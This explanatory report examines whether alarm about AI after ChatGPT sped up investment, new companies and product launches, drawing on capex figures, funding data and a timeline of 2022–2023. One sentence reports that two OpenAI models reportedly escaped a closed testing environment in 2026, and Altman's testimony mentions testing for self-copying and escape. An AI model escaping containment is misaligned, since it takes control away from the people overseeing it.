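# Did alarm about AI speed up AI? Investment and racing after ChatGPT

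## What does it mean to say that alarm about AI sped it up?

On 30 November 2022, the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary language. In the years that followed, companies spent far more on AI than before, founders started many new AI firms, and new models came out faster. Over the same years, prominent scientists and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction. Some critics argue that the people who raised the alarm, many of whom wanted AI to slow down, sped it up by telling entrepreneurs, investors and governments how powerful the technology would be.

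A few terms recur in this argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets, which in AI mostly means data centres and chips. Much of this spending comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres. These are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta, though Oracle is sometimes included.

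### From research preview to public subject

OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT as a free research preview to collect users' feedback, and listed its faults in the same post. It sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, and slightly rewording a question could change whether it answered correctly. ChatGPT was built on a model from a series that had finished training early that year, so what was new was largely that anyone could talk to it. Few people inside the company expected much. According to an account that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users within five days.

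Before ChatGPT, it was eccentric to discuss AGI in public, and more so to discuss its dangers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT brought the subject a wider audience. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley said that the senators could not have held it a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). During 2023, talk of AI doom moved from San Francisco coffee shops to cable television and the front page of the New York Times, according to OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*. In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that a fire alarm works by making it socially safe to react,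 and that no event would do the same for AGI. The surge in attention after ChatGPT bears on the related question of what people do once an alarm has sounded.

### The warnings of 2023

Four warnings came within about ten weeks, and they asked for quite different things.

The earliest was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter. It is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI announced GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT. It seems to have become public about a week later, since Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, posted a copy to a discussion forum on 29 March. The signatories, eventually more than 31,000 people, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and if the labs did not agree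 to one quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety rules that independent auditors could check. The signatories said explicitly that they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. They also described the labs as already "locked in an out-of-control race", so by their own account the race began before the letter.

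On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, announced that he had left Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and that Google had acted very responsibly. He had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He asked scientists not to expand AI further "until they have understood whether they can control it".

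Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." Asked for specific reforms, he proposed a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke those licences. He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model must pass before release. One test would check whether the model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. None of these proposals required OpenAI to stop building, and Altman also said that US leadership was "critical". Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever having come to plead for regulation before.

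An exchange in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record shows how a listener can hear a different warning from the one given. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an earlier statement of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman answered at length about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. A listener who misses the warning about extinction may still come away thinking that the technology is enormously powerful, and the critics' whole case depends on such listeners.

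The last of the four, the extinction statement, appeared on 30 May and was a single sentence. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leaders from Meta signed. The statement proposed no specific measures. Its organisers hoped to "open up discussion" because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, according to a short preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

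Such warnings have continued. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026).

### Three claims in one

The statement that alarm sped up AI runs together three explanations of why so many people rushed in.

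One explanation is that ChatGPT showed rival companies that the public wanted such a product, and they acted on what they had seen. This is a demonstration effect, a change in behaviour that comes from seeing a working product rather than hearing a warning. Marcus described a case to the senators, saying that OpenAI was by then largely beholden to Microsoft and caught up in a battle between search engines that had "forced Alphabet to rush out products and deemphasize safety". That pressure did not depend on anyone at Alphabet hearing warnings about extinction. Even Techdirt's *2024*, a retrospective hostile to the people it calls doomers, says that ChatGPT set off the generative AI "arms race" and that the doomsday scenarios followed shortly after.

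Others blame outsiders, saying that warnings from writers, researchers and campaigners drew in founders, funders and states. Ben Landau-Taylor wrote in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) that activists who hoped to slow AI "have only accelerated AI development in the past". An essay in Salon (2024) held the loudest doomers disproportionately responsible for "launching and sustaining" the race. Gary Marcus made a similar complaint in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, especially about those who insisted that AGI was close.

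These critics have more in mind than the letters of 2023. The Salon essay concerns years of papers, books, blog posts and conferences that made AGI a familiar idea, and Keach Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, linked Yudkowsky to the investor Peter Thiel's early AI investments and to DeepMind. Some of this conduct is not warning. A person who fears AI may well speed it up by introducing a founder to an investor or taking a job at a frontier AI company, but the effect would be the same whatever that person believed about extinction. A fair test of the claim has to separate the effect of the alarm from the effects of other things alarmed people did.

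The remaining explanation is that the companies' own warnings worked as advertising. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argued in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that very valuable companies need to be selling very powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Serazio thought the warnings had this effect whether or not the speakers intended it. The charge is now familiar enough that people who give such warnings try to answer it in advance. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, he added, "This is not a marketing stunt."

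Of the explanations for the surge in investment, only outsiders' warnings and companies' warnings make alarm the cause. If the demonstration effect explains the surge, investors would have put in the money even if the signatories had said nothing.

Warnings do not always fit these classes. Professors and chief executives signed the same extinction statement. Hinton spoke as an outsider, but much of his authority came from his ten years at Google. In such cases it makes more sense to ask which audience acted, and whose warning it acted on, than to decide which side a speaker was on.

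### The perversity thesis

The complaint against outsiders is an example of a much older type of argument, which the economist Albert Hirschman (1988) named the perversity thesis in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*. According to this thesis, an attempt to push society in one direction ends with society "moving all right, but in the opposite direction". Hirschman distinguished this from the milder complaints that a policy missed its goal or cost more than anyone foresaw.

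Hirschman found the argument in many disputes. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution's pursuit of liberty would end in the rule of an "ignoble oligarchy". Critics of the English Poor Laws held that relief for the poor produced more poverty, and Charles Murray said much the same of American welfare programmes in 1984. Most of Hirschman's examples are conservatives attacking reforms whose aims they professed to share, though he adds in a footnote that any group out of power may argue this way. The AI case is closer to the one in the footnote, because Marcus asked the Senate for stricter oversight of AI than existed, and so his quarrel with the doomers is at least partly among people who want restraint.

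Hirschman stressed equally that perverse effects are much rarer than the people who invoke them suppose. The argument is simple and surprising, and it makes whoever uses it appear to have seen what everyone else missed. More often, a side effect reduces an action's benefit without reversing it. Seat belts may make some drivers careless and so cause a few accidents, but Hirschman thought it quite unlikely that they raise total deaths. Most local accounts of a 1936 Colombian land reform held that it had backfired completely, because landowners responded by evicting the tenants it was supposed to help. After going through the historical record, Hirschman concluded that these accounts had defamed the law and that it had achieved much of its purpose.

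Hirschman's reasons for doubting perverse effects are grounds to ask for evidence before accepting that the AI warnings backfired, though one of them is weaker here than in his own examples. He expected such effects to be uncommon partly because governments make policy in repeated small steps and correct what goes wrong. The main warnings of 2023 all came in one spring, which left little time to notice a bad effect and adjust.

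The companies' warnings fit the thesis less well. Altman asked for licences and American leadership, not for a slowdown. If his testimony brought OpenAI more investors, then alarm did speed up AI, but it did not backfire, because a chief executive would want more investors.

### What would count as proof

Alarm about AI sped it up only if development went faster than it would have without the warnings. Suppose spending would have tripled without them. If it actually quadrupled, the warnings may have sped up development. If it only doubled, they may have slowed development, even though spending still rose steeply.

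The order of events therefore proves little on its own. *Ethical AI*, a teaching resource from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, contrasts the pause letter and Altman's testimony with the "breakneck race" among companies less than two years later. The contrast is real, but we would see the same thing if the warnings had no effect. Hirschman called that kind of claim the futility thesis, and noted that it is hard to argue futility and perversity at the same time. Critics who point out that companies kept building after the pause letter have evidence that it failed, but to show that it backfired they need more, such as a founder, an investor or an official who acted because of a warning and would otherwise have acted later or not at all.

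The effect of alarm is also hard to isolate because ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused much of the alarm and quite possibly much of the investment. Hinton changed his mind after watching the systems improve. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) called sounding the alarm "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era". Alarm and spending would have risen together in those years even if neither had influenced the other.

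The answer also depends on which warnings we imagine had never been made. OpenAI, DeepMind and ChatGPT would still have existed without the four warnings from the spring of 2023, but they might not have without two decades of writing about dangerous AI. A critic could therefore be wrong about the 2023 letters and right about the decades of writing. The answer depends on the meaning of "faster" too, since a warning could bring in more money or more companies without bringing more capable systems any sooner.

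The claim that alarm sped up AI does not depend on whether the warnings were true. Anyone who warns that AI will be powerful enough to be dangerous is also saying that it will be powerful, and an investor can act on that alone. Serazio grants that the risks can be real and that talk of them can still sell the product. In February 2024 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* noted that doomers and boosters alike regard AI as immensely powerful, and called this "probably true" and also "a self-serving view". So proof that the warnings sped up AI would not show that the danger was imaginary. Someone who is sure of the danger can't dismiss the claim on that ground either, since many of those who gave the warnings most wanted to prevent faster development.

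## How much did AI spending, new companies and product launches grow after ChatGPT?

The hyperscalers spent $159 billion on capex in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and analysts expect them to spend about $777 billion in 2026. The yearly totals below come from the investment company Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, and the growth rates are calculated from those totals.

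| Year | Capex | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% |
| 2026 (expected) | $777 billion | +87% |

Capital spending was already growing quickly before ChatGPT, by an average of 28% a year between 2020 and 2022. A decade ago, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent $31 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg calculation cited in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). If spending had kept growing at 28% a year after 2022, it would have reached about $427 billion in 2026. This estimate is rough, because two pandemic years are a poor basis for a trend, but it suggests that the part of the 2026 total left to attribute to ChatGPT or the warnings is closer to $350 billion than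 to the full $777 billion.

*Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that capital spending by the same four companies plus Oracle has grown by 70% a year since March 2023. The group fitted a curve of constant percentage growth to quarterly spending from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025. The exact result was 72%, with a likely range of 66% to 78%. Starting from 2023 raises the figure somewhat, because spending was low that year. Vanguard's totals also grow by 72% a year from 2023, but by only 49% a year from 2022.

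Growth has nevertheless sped up each year since the dip. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX* on the blog Platformonomics. Amazon and Alphabet both more than doubled their spending. In all of 2023, the four companies spent $155 billion. Their combined spending plans for 2026 rose from just over $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

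### The dip of 2023

Capex fell slightly in 2023, the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement. Judging by the companies' own accounts, the fall had more ordinary causes than these warnings, though it could be read as a sign that the warnings slowed spending or at least didn't raise it.

Two of the four companies cut their capital spending. Amazon reduced its purchases of property and equipment from $63.6 billion to $52.7 billion, and Meta (2024) reduced its own from $31.4 billion to $27.3 billion. Alphabet (2024) reported a rise of about 2%, to $32.3 billion. Microsoft's capital spending, including leased equipment, rose 45% to $41.2 billion, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2024). Microsoft's increase of $12.8 billion offset most of the $15 billion that Amazon and Meta cut.

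Amazon's cut was largely in warehouse spending. It had doubled its delivery network during the pandemic and built too much, and in mid-2023 its finance chief told investors to expect lower spending on fulfilment and transport, as S&P Global (2023) noted. Spending by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, also fell by about 10%, its first decline. But counting only AWS's share of Amazon's spending, the four companies' capex rose in 2023, from roughly $120 billion to $126 billion. Meta lowered its spending plans partly because it was switching to a new data centre design that it said could support both AI and other work.

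An increase of 5% is small for the year after ChatGPT, probably because data centres take a long time to build. A company needs land, permits, a grid connection and scarce components before it can spend very much. Fitzgerald estimated that Google needed more than a year after ChatGPT to speed up its building noticeably. The first sign is in Alphabet's accounts for the last quarter of 2023, when it bought $11.0 billion of property and equipment, 45% more than in the same quarter of 2022. Companies also changed what they bought before they spent more in total. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips surged in 2023 and has since grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year.

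This delay makes it hard to separate causes using capex. The jump in 2024 reflects plans that executives made largely in 2023, after they had seen ChatGPT succeed and heard the warnings. Microsoft, which was hosting ChatGPT, is the most informative case because it moved first. In Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025), Fitzgerald guessed that Microsoft had started to speed up its spending in late 2022, some months before the pause letter.

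### Why published totals disagree

Bloomberg put the four companies' capital spending in 2025 at $359 billion, while Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* put it at $416 billion. Finance leases probably explain much of the difference. They let a company get servers at once and pay for them over their useful life, so a count of cash purchases leaves out those servers. Microsoft acquired about $29 billion of equipment this way in 2025, a quarter of its capital spending.

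Amazon's capital spending for 2022 has three correct figures, depending on what is counted. The company bought $63.6 billion of property and equipment that year. Its finance chief gave a figure of $59 billion, which subtracts the money Amazon received from incentives and from selling property and equipment, and adds equipment leases. Fitzgerald's method subtracts nothing and adds both equipment leases and buildings that others put up for Amazon to lease, which gives $67.5 billion. These differences in definition also explain why the fall in 2023 is 17% by one count and 20% by another. Epoch AI avoids this problem by taking the same items from every company's regulatory filings.

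Analysts also disagree about which companies to include. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, includes up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, for a total of as much as $828 billion in 2026. Epoch AI includes Oracle instead. Vanguard doesn't name its companies, but it probably counts Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, because its totals for 2023 and 2025 are within a billion dollars of Fitzgerald's for those four.

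All of these totals include spending on things other than AI. Nearly $40 billion of Amazon's capex in 2025, for example, went to its business outside AWS. The companies do not publish the share that goes to AI, but Fitzgerald once estimated it for Microsoft from the rise in capex as a share of revenue. By that estimate, AI added about $9 billion in 2023, or 22% of Microsoft's capex. Microsoft had the strongest reason to hurry, so this small share suggests that most hyperscaler spending in 2023 had little to do with ChatGPT.

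The figures also leave out some AI spending. Microsoft rents billions of dollars of AI computing from smaller companies such as CoreWeave and records the rent as a running cost. Meta owns only 20% of its large data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which together should cost $41 billion. It will lease them once they open.

### Venture funding

Funding for young AI companies rose within months of ChatGPT's release. Companies making generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, raised just over $5 billion in 2022 and more than $21 billion in the first nine months of 2023, according to PitchBook data in Financial Advisor. Much of this money came from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so venture funding and capital spending partly reflect decisions by the same few companies.

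The figures for later years come from S&P Global, whose definitions differ. Struta (2025) counted about $29 billion for 2023 and over $56 billion for 2024, including private equity. A later analysis by Struta (2025) covered only venture capital and counted $37.2 billion for 2024 and $73.6 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The 2025 figure is nearly double the 2024 figure because it includes a single $40 billion round for OpenAI. Without that round, the total would be about $34 billion, a pace only modestly ahead of 2024.

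AI companies of all kinds, not just those making generative AI, raised $65 billion worldwide in 2023, $114 billion in 2024 and $211 billion in 2025, according to Crunchbase figures in TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026). The 2025 total was half of all venture capital in the world. In the first three quarters of 2026, venture investors put $698.3 billion into companies of every kind, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026).

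In the United States, AI's share of venture money has climbed steeply:

- In 2024, AI companies took $97 billion of $209 billion, or 46%, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Funding Hit a Record $97 Billion in 2024* (2025).
- In 2025 their share was 65%, according to GamesBeat's *U.S. Q4 VC investment results should renew optimism for 2026*.
- In the first three quarters of 2026 it was 83% of $515.8 billion, as Dominguez (2026), in *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*, reported.

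But AI investment had boomed before ChatGPT. According to PitchBook's *Q4 2024 AI & ML VC Trends*, the quarterly record of $45.9 billion, set in 2021, stood until the last quarter of 2024, two years after ChatGPT and well over a year after the extinction statement. In 2023, investors were shifting money into generative AI faster than they were increasing their total investment in AI.

The money has also grown much faster than the number of companies receiving it. PitchBook found that funding for AI companies rose 48% in 2024, while the number of deals was almost flat at 9,262. In 2025, rounds of $100 million or more made up 77% of all AI funding. The surge was therefore more a matter of leading companies getting more money than of more companies getting funded. The four largest hyperscalers also spent about twice as much on capital expenditure in 2025 as the total venture funding for AI that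 year. Anyone who attributes the surge to alarm therefore has to explain mainly the decisions of a handful of boards, and only secondarily what persuaded thousands of founders.

### The new entrants

Several well-funded companies that train their own models started after ChatGPT. These are some of the most important, with their early or notable funding rounds.

| Company | Founded | Funding |
|---|---|---|
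| xAI (United States) | March 2023 | $6 billion in the last quarter of 2024 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | March 2023 | Over $1 billion in February 2024 |
| Mistral AI (France) | April 2023 | €105 million in June 2023; €1.7 billion in September 2025 |
| DeepSeek (China) | July 2023 | Money from its founder's hedge fund, High-Flyer |
| Safe Superintelligence (United States and Israel) | June 2024 | $1 billion in September 2024; $2 billion in April 2025 |
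| Thinking Machines Lab (United States) | February 2025 | $2 billion in July 2025 |
| Project Prometheus (United States) | 2025 | $6.2 billion in 2025 |

Investors became willing to put much more money into companies with less evidence that they would succeed. Mistral raised €105 million in 2023, then a startling sum for a company about two months old. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, which the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati had started that February, raised about $2 billion before releasing a product. Safe Superintelligence raised its first $1 billion within three months of its founding, after telling investors that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

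Venture figures are a bad guide to AI investment in China. DeepSeek, for example, used money from a hedge fund to develop its early models, and that spending scarcely appears in counts of startup investment. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that Chinese government funds also put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, though most of that period came before ChatGPT.

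The biggest funding rounds, though, have mostly gone to companies founded before ChatGPT came out. According to PitchBook, the five largest rounds of the last quarter of 2024 went to the data company Databricks ($10 billion), OpenAI ($6.6 billion), xAI ($6 billion), the driverless taxi company Waymo ($5.6 billion) and Anthropic ($4 billion). Only xAI is younger than ChatGPT, and it received less than a fifth of the total. Anthropic also raised the largest US round of the last quarter of 2025, at $15 billion. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, both before the warnings of 2023.

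### Product launches

The pace of releases is harder to measure than money, and the obvious measures do not show a steady rise. Earlier editions of Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 61 notable American models in 2023 and 40 in 2024, and 15 notable Chinese models in each year. For 2025, the Index counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, Quartz reported. These counts also depend on a judgement about which models are notable, and that standard probably gets stricter as models become common.

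The time between OpenAI's numbered GPT generations has hardly shrunk either. GPT-4 (March 2023) came out 33 months after GPT-3 (June 2020), and GPT-5 (August 2025) came out 29 months after GPT-4.

In 2023, more companies released models to the public, and they replaced them more often. Google had described two large language models, LaMDA and PaLM, before ChatGPT, but had kept them largely to itself. Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. Anthropic launched Claude in March, on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-4, and Google opened its chatbot Bard a week later. Google gave Bard a new model in May, Anthropic and Meta released second versions of their models in July, and Google announced Gemini in December. That makes eight launches by four companies in one year. Updates between generations have since become routine. OpenAI followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 within ten months, since Epoch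 AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compared the two on 1 June 2026.

Some of this growth came from companies becoming more willing to release models they already had. Google's PaLM was working in April 2022 but, like the model behind ChatGPT, did not become available to the public until months later. Releasing a model that would otherwise have stayed in the laboratory makes the race look faster and may well make it more dangerous, but it doesn't make the model more capable. Computing power is a better guide to how fast capabilities can grow, and it has clearly increased. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity companies add each quarter doubles every nine months. According to its *AI data centers*, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

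### How much of the spending does revenue support?

Poleg found in *Hyperscaler capex vs. revenue* that capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown more than twice as fast as their revenue since 2021. In 2025 Meta spent 44% of its revenue on capital investment and Microsoft 39%.

Together, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft still brought in enough cash from their operations to cover their capex over the past year, but only just. Their combined free cash flow, the operating cash left after capex, was $62.4 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter alone, free cash flow was negative for all of them except Microsoft. They are making up the difference by borrowing and selling shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that worry about the spending helped erase more than $1 trillion from the value of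 Nasdaq 100 companies on 30 October, although a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed.

Much of the cash that pays for AI comes from older businesses such as search advertising and online shopping, some of which are slowing. AI revenue covers a smaller part, which outsiders cannot calculate exactly because the companies report AI together with other cloud services. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, took in $33.2 billion in the third quarter, 48% more than a year earlier, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на ШІ попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Fitzgerald's totals imply that Microsoft's capex in the same quarter was about $45 billion. So even if all of Azure's revenue had come from AI, it would have covered only about three-quarters of that capex. The comparison is harsh, because the equipment will earn money for years. Alphabet, for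 example, expects its servers to last six years and its data centres between seven and forty.

Some of the cloud companies' AI revenue also depends on investors, and would be lost if those investors lost confidence. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Cloud companies count their share of that spending as sales, and two of them, Amazon and Google, also invest in Anthropic. Anthropic's customers pay for part of the spending, and Stanford HAI describes AI companies' revenue as growing at historically fast rates.

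They could not cut spending quickly in response. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to buy another $924 billion of computing capacity, equipment and energy in the coming years, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026.

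## Was it the product or the warnings that started the corporate race?

Today's spending plans go back to decisions that a few companies made between November 2022 and the summer of 2023. The emails, recordings and interviews that reporters later obtained from inside several of these companies are direct evidence of what executives were worried about when they made some of those decisions.

### OpenAI's hurried release

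OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November 2022, executives instead told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, using an updated version of an older model. ChatGPT came out 13 days after that instruction. According to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted, some of the executives worried that rival companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 was out. They also thought that feedback on the older model would help them improve the new one.

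In Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the decision to release ChatGPT as more of a gamble. Early testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about, and an attempt to build expert chatbots for particular professions had struggled, partly because of a lack of data. Releasing ChatGPT to everyone was close to a last resort. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, though it says the timing was a coincidence.

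These accounts are compatible, and none of them involves warnings about AI. They also show that companies were competing before ChatGPT existed. Meta had released a chatbot, BlenderBot, some months earlier, and had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. Both had failed, but OpenAI had some reason to expect a rival to do better soon.

Altman then tried to restrain the excitement. Two people familiar with his views told the Times he feared that hype would provoke a regulatory backlash or make people expect too much of later releases. He publicly called ChatGPT "incredibly limited". When Brockman tweeted in December that it had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet. At an event for investors on 12 January 2023, he said such systems look incredible in a first demonstration but show their weaknesses after a hundred uses.

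This is some evidence against the theory that the companies' warnings were advertising, because a chief executive who wanted as much excitement as possible would be unlikely to hide his user numbers. But Altman was playing down only the product. At the same event he said that the good case for AI was so good that "you sound like a crazy person talking about it", and that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". The advertising theory is mainly about claims like these about future AI, not claims about the chatbot people could already use.

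### Google and Microsoft respond

ChatGPT threatened Google's main source of income, advertising, which brought in more than 80% of its revenue. People who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an ad. In December 2022 Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google reassigned teams from research and from its Trust and Safety department to work on new AI products until a conference in May. One executive called the effort make or break for Google's future.

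Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has denied that he issued a code red himself but told an interviewer that he had urged teams to move quickly, as Search Engine Journal noted. According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), ChatGPT changed the company's whole agenda in nine days.

Another New York Times report, reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, gives the best evidence of how this worked inside Google. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told the executives who reviewed advanced technology that Pichai was pushing hard to release AI and that they should fast-track it. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Jen Gennai, who directed Google's Responsible Innovation group, gave her staff this summary of his message: "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." In March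 two of her reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release because they thought it was not ready, but Gennai removed the recommendation. She told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release. ChatGPT made the company willing to accept more risk. There was a similar shift at Meta, where employees circulated memos urging faster approval of AI products, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

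In 2025 Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He has an interest in saying so, because it makes Google look less like it needed a push from a startup. But if he is right, even ChatGPT brought Google's first chatbot forward by only a few months.

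Microsoft had started earlier. In 2019, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Bill Gates and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that he had been wrong to be "highly dismissive" of rivals' work on game-playing AI. According to Fortune (2024), he began to take rivals' work more seriously when they built language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019.

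In the summer of 2022, Nadella got an early look at OpenAI's newest model. He asked it to translate the Persian poet Rumi into Urdu and write the result in English letters, and it did. He then pushed every product team at Microsoft to adopt AI. This was also a demonstration effect, but it happened in private, months before the public saw ChatGPT. The timing fits Fitzgerald's guess that Microsoft's capital spending began to speed up in late 2022.

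In late January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI. OpenAI's finances did not yet justify that sum. Documents that Kahn saw projected less than $30 million in revenue for 2022 and a loss of $544.5 million, with revenue passing $1 billion in 2024. But Microsoft was also interested in search, which had earned Google $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022. Google had more than 90% of that market and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had about 3%, so even a small shift would be worth a lot. Microsoft's total investment of $13 billion was only 15% of its pretax profits over the previous year.

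Microsoft released a version of Bing with OpenAI's technology on 7 February, so quickly that it caught Google off guard, Mollman (2023) wrote that week. In March Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error in this moment to worry about things" that the company could fix later. He reasoned that when the industry shifts to a new technology, the first company with a product wins in the long term simply because it started first, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks." He also wrote that speed was "even more important than ever", according to Weise and Metz in *A.I.’s big year*.

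Microsoft had moved most of its Ethics and Society team to other groups in October, and it laid off the rest in mid-March, although it said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. By 29 March, when the pause letter was circulating, cuts to such teams had also been reported at Amazon (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*).

### The order of events

The table sets the main commercial moves beside the warnings.

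| Date | Commercial move | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| December 2022 | Google's "code red" | |
| 12 January 2023 | | Altman's "lights-out for all of us" remark |
| Late January | Microsoft announces up to $10 billion for OpenAI | |
| 7 February | Microsoft launches the new Bing | |
| 9 March | Elon Musk incorporates X.AI | |
| 14 March | OpenAI announces GPT-4 | |
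| 21 March | Google opens Bard | |
| 22 March | | Date on the pause letter, public about a week later |
| 1 May | | Hinton announces that he has left Google |
| 10 May | Google announces generative AI in its search engine | |
| 16 May | | Altman testifies to the Senate |
| 24 May | Nvidia forecasts a jump in sales | |
| 30 May | | Extinction statement |
| 12 July | Musk launches xAI publicly | |

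ChatGPT, the code red, Microsoft's investment, the new Bing, GPT-4 and Bard all came before the pause letter, so the letter can't have caused them. The race had also reached the companies that supply AI developers before the extinction statement came out. On 24 May, six days before the statement, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI, told investors to expect about $11 billion in sales the next quarter, when analysts had expected about $7 billion. It could forecast that much only because customers were already ordering the chips.

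Nvidia's market value reached $1 trillion on 30 May, according to *Boardwalk Empire* (2024), a survey of generative AI's economic effects. Most of the $200 billion rise had come earlier, on the day after the sales forecast, but *Boardwalk Empire* treats it as a single day's gain. That makes it easier to think that the extinction statement, also released on 30 May, had excited investors.

Some of the warnings in the spring of 2023 were reactions to the products and the race to release them, whether or not those warnings went on to speed up the race. On 24 March the historian Yuval Harari and two co-authors argued in the New York Times that the race to dominate the market "should not set the speed" at which companies release AI, as Fortune (2023) reported. The signatories of the pause letter objected to the same race. The letter came out during a run of launches, including OpenAI's plug-ins,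 which let GPT-4 connect to other services and to the internet, according to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*.

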